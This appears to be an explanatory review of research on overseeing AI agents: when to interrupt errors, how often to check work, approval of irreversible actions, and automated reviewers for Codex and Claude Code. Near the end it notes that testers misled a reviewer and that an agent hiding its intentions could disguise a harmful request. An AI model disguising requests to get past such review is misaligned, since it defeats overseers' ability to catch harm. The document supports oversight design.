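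At Claude 3.7 Sonnet's recovery rate, stepping in at once is worthwhile if the extra damage from waiting would exceed 0.8 times the harm of an interruption. At Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate, the threshold is 1.9 times. Better recovery therefore justifies waiting in some cases where an overseer should have stepped in at once with the older model, but only when the extra damage would be modest.

When agents recover, they usually do so quickly. The median is two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, although the slowest recoveries took 78 and 48 steps. A person can therefore wait briefly and then reconsider whether to step in. In desktop tasks, an agent that has not recovered within two steps has at most a 38% chance of recovering, down from 55% at the start.

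An agent's earlier recoveries in the same run also help predict whether it will recover again. After recovering from one error, agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type but only 47.5% of later errors of other types. The researchers suggest that agents reuse what worked before, though some types of error may also just be easier for an agent to fix. Either way, a person who has just watched an agent fix a wrong click has good reason to wait when it makes another.

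How much an intervention is worth also depends on the other errors in the run. Of the 727 runs with errors whose outcomes the researchers compared, agents completed the task in:

- 60.0% of runs where they recovered from every error
- 18.0% of runs where they recovered from some errors
- 20.6% of runs where they recovered from none

Agents did no better when they recovered from only some errors than when they recovered from none. The runs with partial recovery may have involved harder tasks, since each must have had at least two errors. But the result also suggests that fixing one error often does not save a run if another remains.

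### Predicting which errors will last

An average recovery rate only roughly indicates whether an agent will recover from a particular error. The researchers therefore built a program, ReCoF, that examines up to five steps ending at the error and predicts whether the agent will recover. In tests, it identified 75% of the errors that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did not recover from, 64% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 59% for Kimi K2.5. About 70% of its warnings were correct. Asking an AI model to make the prediction identified 57%, 57% and 44%, respectively.

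Of 100 errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 34 will last. ReCoF would flag about 30 of the 100, including 22 of those that will last, and miss the other 12. The table shows the total time lost, in minutes, if each interruption takes five minutes and always works.

| Extra damage per unrecovered error | Step in every time | Always wait | Follow the predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 500 | 204 | 222 |
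| 5 minutes | 500 | 340 | 270 |
| 1 hour | 500 | 2,210 | 930 |

The predictor is the best choice only in the middle row. When waiting does little extra damage, its false alarms waste more time than its correct alarms save. Once the extra damage exceeds about 24 minutes, stepping in every time is better because the 12 errors the predictor misses waste too much time.

Even this is optimistic, because the researchers gave ReCoF the location of each error. In practice, a person or another program would have to detect the error first. The researchers also made no interventions, so the results don't show whether acting on the predictions would have helped.

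### Interventions that fail or do harm

*Sentry* (Ji, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tests interventions directly, using a system of the same name that monitors an agent as it works. If the agent proposes an invalid action, Sentry prompts it for a valid one. If the agent is stuck in a loop or reasoning from unsupported claims, Sentry diagnoses the problem, retrieves up to five lessons from similar recoveries, and gives the agent advice. It then reviews the next ten steps and saves a new lesson only if the agent has recovered.

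To measure the effect of Sentry's advice, the researchers took 200 points where Sentry stepped in and continued each run from the same state both with and without the advice. The agent recovered in 60.5% of cases with the advice and 33.5% without. The final score was higher with the advice in 74 pairs, the same in 101 and lower in 25. Some of these differences may be due to chance, but the result is good evidence that the advice helped overall and sometimes did harm.

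The earlier rule assumed that stepping in always works. Suppose instead that it resolves the error with probability $g$, and that there will be no later opportunity. Stepping in then costs $C + (1-g)D$ and waiting costs $(1-p)D$, so stepping in is better when

$$(g-p)\,D > C.$$

With Sentry's figures, $g - p$ is 0.27, so the damage at stake must be at least 3.7 times the loss the interruption causes.

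Checking whether the agent needs help at all also matters. Without this check, Sentry's average score on WebShop, the simulated online shop, fell from 0.47 to 0.14, below the 0.17 the agent scored with no help.

Sentry used 54% more tokens than the agent alone. It added about 46 seconds per task on one benchmark and saved about as much on another, where it got agents out of loops. The researchers tested it with only two models, of 9 billion and 120 billion parameters, so its effect on the strongest agents is unknown.

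Stepping in can make an agent perform worse, even when failures are predicted accurately. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict when a run would fail. It scored 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When it predicted failure, the software either undid the agent's last action or added a warning. On questions that required combining several documents, these interventions cut the success rate of the model MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to less than 39%. GLM-4.7 lost at most about four percentage points.

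The explanation is that interventions also disrupt runs that would have succeeded. Let $f$ be the share of runs that fail without help, $r$ the share of those that the intervention rescues, and $s$ the share of otherwise successful runs that it spoils. The success rate changes by

$$f\,r - (1-f)\,s,$$

which is positive only if $f > s/(r+s)$. In a pilot test of a third model on simulated household tasks, $r$ was about 12% and $s$ about 56%, so the intervention would help only if the agent failed more than 82% of the time. It failed 89% of the time, and in the full test the best intervention raised its success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot estimate of $s$ is rough because so few runs succeeded.

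With the same $r$ and $s$, an agent that fails half the time would lose 22 percentage points. An intervention that helps a weak agent can therefore harm its better successor, so developers need to test it again with each new model. Vasudev and colleagues recommend a 50-task pilot for this. Their interventions were crude, and telling an agent only that an error had occurred also helped little in OS-RecoveryEval. A person who can explain what went wrong should rescue more runs, but may still disrupt some.

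A careful rule for stepping in can avoid much of this harm. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent missing or outdated information about a simulated house, then continued each run both with and without a fresh look at its surroundings. They used these pairs to train a program that estimates whether the agent's information is wrong and how likely the agent is to succeed with and without another look. The program intervenes only if the expected benefit is large enough. In 300 new test runs, it raised the success rate from 70.3% to 73.3%, or nine more successes, and never intervened when the agent's information was correct.

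### The interval between checks

In the cases discussed so far, someone or something has already noticed the error. Silent errors may be found only when a person checks the work, so someone must decide how often to check.

Suppose a person checks after every $\tau$ hours of agent work. Let $C$ now be the time one check takes, and $\lambda$ the number of unrecovered errors per hour. When a check reveals an error, the agent has to redo everything since the last check. The cost per hour of agent work is then about

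$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \lambda\tau.$$

The first term is time spent checking, which falls as the interval gets longer. The second is work redone, which rises. Setting the derivative, $-C/\tau^2 + \lambda$, to zero gives the best interval:

$$\tau^* = \sqrt{C/\lambda}.$$

The table gives the results for a six-minute check.

| Unrecovered errors | Best interval | Checking per hour of agent work | Work redone per hour |
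|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 hours | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 6 minutes |
| One per 100 hours | 3.2 hours | 1.9 minutes | 1.9 minutes |

If an agent that makes one error an hour went from recovering from 90% of its errors to 99%, it would move from the first row to the second. It would have a tenth as many failures but would still need about a third as many checks, because with a longer interval between checks, each remaining failure loses 3.2 hours of work instead of one.

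The formula resembles one that computer scientists have used since the 1970s to decide how often a long computation should save its progress. If a crash is noticed immediately, it destroys half an interval's work on average, and the best interval between saves is $\sqrt{2C\mu}$, where $C$ is the time to save and $\mu$ is the average time between crashes. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (Aupy, Benoit and colleagues, 2013) studies silent errors, which are found only by verification. With one verification per save, the computer has to redo the whole interval after an error, so the factor of 2 disappears from the formula.

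Aupy and colleagues also point out that a saved copy may contain a silent error. They therefore verify immediately before saving, so that there is always a correct copy to return to. For an agent's work, this means saving a copy after each successful check and keeping it until the next check succeeds. An automatic backup made at midnight offers less protection because it may contain an undetected mistake.

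The formula gives equal weight to an hour of the agent's time and an hour of the person's. If the agent's time is worth a quarter as much, the best interval doubles, but having a tenth as many failures still lengthens the interval by a factor of 3.2.

Other changes to the assumptions reduce the savings from a better agent. If people miss 30% of errors at each check, for example, the one-hour interval should shrink to about 50 minutes. If errors compound, so that the damage grows with the square of the time since the last check, cutting failures tenfold makes the best interval only 2.2 times as long.

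The time needed to read the agent's work may matter most. Suppose each check takes three minutes, plus three more for every hour of work under review. The reading time per hour of agent work is the same however often the person checks, so it does not affect the best interval. At that interval, checking takes 7.2 minutes per hour of agent work if the agent makes one unrecovered error per 10 hours, and 4.3 minutes if it makes one per 100 hours. A 90% drop in unrecovered errors therefore reduces checking time by only 40%. To save more time, the reviewer would have to read faster or read only part of the work.

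### Checking more often when a run is in trouble

Checking at fixed intervals works well when the error rate is constant, but errors cluster in troubled runs. By the square-root rule, a run with ten times the usual error rate needs checking about three times as often.

*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested how often an automated monitor should check an agent's work. GPT-5.2 reviewed the work of an agent running the smaller GPT-5-mini every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and gave it advice. The agent attempted 300 software repairs, 155 of which it had failed without the monitor. It solved 23.9% of those when the monitor checked every three steps and 14.2% when it checked every 15. On the 145 repairs it had solved alone, its success rate was at least 88% at every interval, but checking every three steps used 50% more tokens than checking every 15.

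The Cadence system begins with frequent checks. If a check finds that the run is healthy or has only minor problems, the system offers advice and lengthens the interval between checks by a fixed amount, up to a limit. If it finds a serious problem, the system discards the agent's next action before it takes effect, asks for a different one, and returns to the shortest interval. Cadence solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than the agent alone with one version of the agent software, and 47 more with another. These gains reflect the monitor's ability as well as the timing of its checks.

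People cannot check every three steps, so fewer, better-placed checks are more practical. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that chooses where in a task to ask a person for confirmation. It uses each step's estimated chance of success and the time needed to check the work, find an error and redo the affected steps. It works backwards from the end of the task to calculate which next check would minimize the expected remaining time.

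In an experiment, 48 people supervised simulated agents that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. Checking at intermediate points, rather than once at the end, cut the average time per task by 13.5%, from 265 seconds to 229, and 81% of participants preferred it. Each check was also 38% quicker on average, because people had fewer steps to consider at once.

The benefit of intermediate checks depended on when the error happened. They reduced the time taken by about 29% when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late. An early error affects more of the later work, so catching it saves more time.

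The experiment probably overstates the savings for reliable agents. Every task in the main comparison contained an error. Even at the modest per-step accuracy that Zhou and colleagues assumed (87.5% to 93%), about a third of runs would have no errors, and intermediate checks would only slow those runs down. The model also measures every cost in time and treats every error as correctable. The researchers left mandatory checks before high-stakes actions for future work.

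### Why irreversible actions need approval first

A periodic check can limit how much work an agent has to redo, but it cannot recall an email. Let $\nu$ be the number of irreversible errors per hour and $L$ the loss from each. The cost per hour of agent work becomes

$$\frac{C}{\tau} + \lambda\tau + \nu L.$$

The last term does not contain $\tau$, so checking more often does not reduce it.

A check can prevent irreversible harm only if it catches the wrong belief behind an action before the agent acts on it. If an agent forms such a belief ten minutes before it overwrites data, an hourly check has a one-in-six chance of falling within those ten minutes. If the interval grows to 3.2 hours because the agent has become more reliable, the chance drops to about one in 19.

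A delay before an action takes effect can make periodic checks useful again. If deleted data stay recoverable for four hours, a reviewer who checks every 3.2 hours can restore them in time. A two-hour delay would be enough for hourly checks but not for checks every 3.2 hours. A company that starts checking its agents less often should therefore lengthen such delays.

Where no delay is possible, someone has to review the action beforehand. Suppose the action is wrong with probability $q$, the reviewer notices with probability $a$, and the review costs $A$. Approval is worthwhile if

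$$q\,a\,L > A.$$

If an action has a 1% chance of being wrong, a two-minute review that catches half of all mistakes is worthwhile only when a mistake would cause a loss equivalent to more than about seven hours of work. If the agent improves and only 0.1% of these actions are wrong, the threshold rises to about 67 hours. Requiring approval might then no longer be worthwhile for a routine email to a customer, but it still would be for deleting the customer database.

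As an agent makes fewer mistakes, the need for approval falls faster than the need for checks. If wrong actions become ten times rarer, the potential loss must be ten times larger to justify requiring approval. The agent still needs about a third as many checks when its unrecovered errors fall by the same factor. For the most harmful actions, approval remains worthwhile even at a very low error rate, provided the reviewer would notice a mistake.

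### People, automated reviewers and agents that ask

Whether a person would notice a problem depends partly on what the approval request shows. *AllPath* (2026) describes a deployed trading agent that needs a person's approval. Each request shows the price when the agent decided to trade, the current price, the change between them, and whether the market is open. If the agent proposes a change to a file, the system compares the proposal with the file's current version, since the file may have changed after the proposal was made. The labels also need to be accurate. The system once showed the time an order was submitted as the time it was filled, which misled the operator for 17 hours.

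For the billing script, a similar request could show how many records from each year would change, with a few examples before and after conversion. These details might remind an engineer of the London server, while the command alone would not.

Automated reviewers can handle far more requests than people can. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe the one that OpenAI uses with Codex, its coding agent. Codex works in a sandbox, a restricted environment in which it can act without approval. When it needs to do something outside the sandbox, a separate agent reviews the request. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's own use:

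- 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox.
- The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7.
- After 4 of the refusals, Codex found a safer way to continue.
- After the other 3, it stopped and asked the user.

Manual approval would have interrupted a person for all 720 requests. The reviewer refused 90.3% of invented cases in which agents went too far, such as by deleting data or weakening security.

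The reviewer receives only requests to leave the sandbox, so it can't protect important data whose only copy is inside. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the reviewer, and that an agent hiding its intentions could make a harmful request look harmless. Setting up the sandbox also takes work, and Anthropic notes that each new capability needs its own configuration.

Some evidence from ordinary use suggests that automated review does at least as well as people. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with human approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose the method themselves, so they may have used the two for different work. In the controlled test, which is stronger evidence, Anthropic's paid testers stopped far fewer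 dangerous commands than the automated check did.

An automated reviewer can also make the remaining human approvals more effective. Suppose 5 of 720 requests are harmful, and the reviewer refuses 90% of those and 0.3% of the rest. It would refuse between six and seven requests, about two thirds of them harmful. If a person checked only these, harmful requests would no longer be rare among the ones they saw. But nobody would check the harmful requests the reviewer approved.

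Agents can also ask for help on their own initiative. When Zhou and colleagues tried nine agent systems, most ran each task without pausing. Some could stop for help, but only when they could not continue, for example because they needed a password. They did not ask people to confirm that the work so far was correct.

An agent can ask about an assumption only if it recognises that the assumption is doubtful, so errors it doesn't notice are the hardest to catch this way. Fixed rules do not depend on the agent's judgement. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, the software hands approvals back to the user after an automated check refuses three actions in a row or 20 in a session. The check is also designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending company secrets to an outside service. To take one of these actions, the user has to leave automatic mode or run the command personally.
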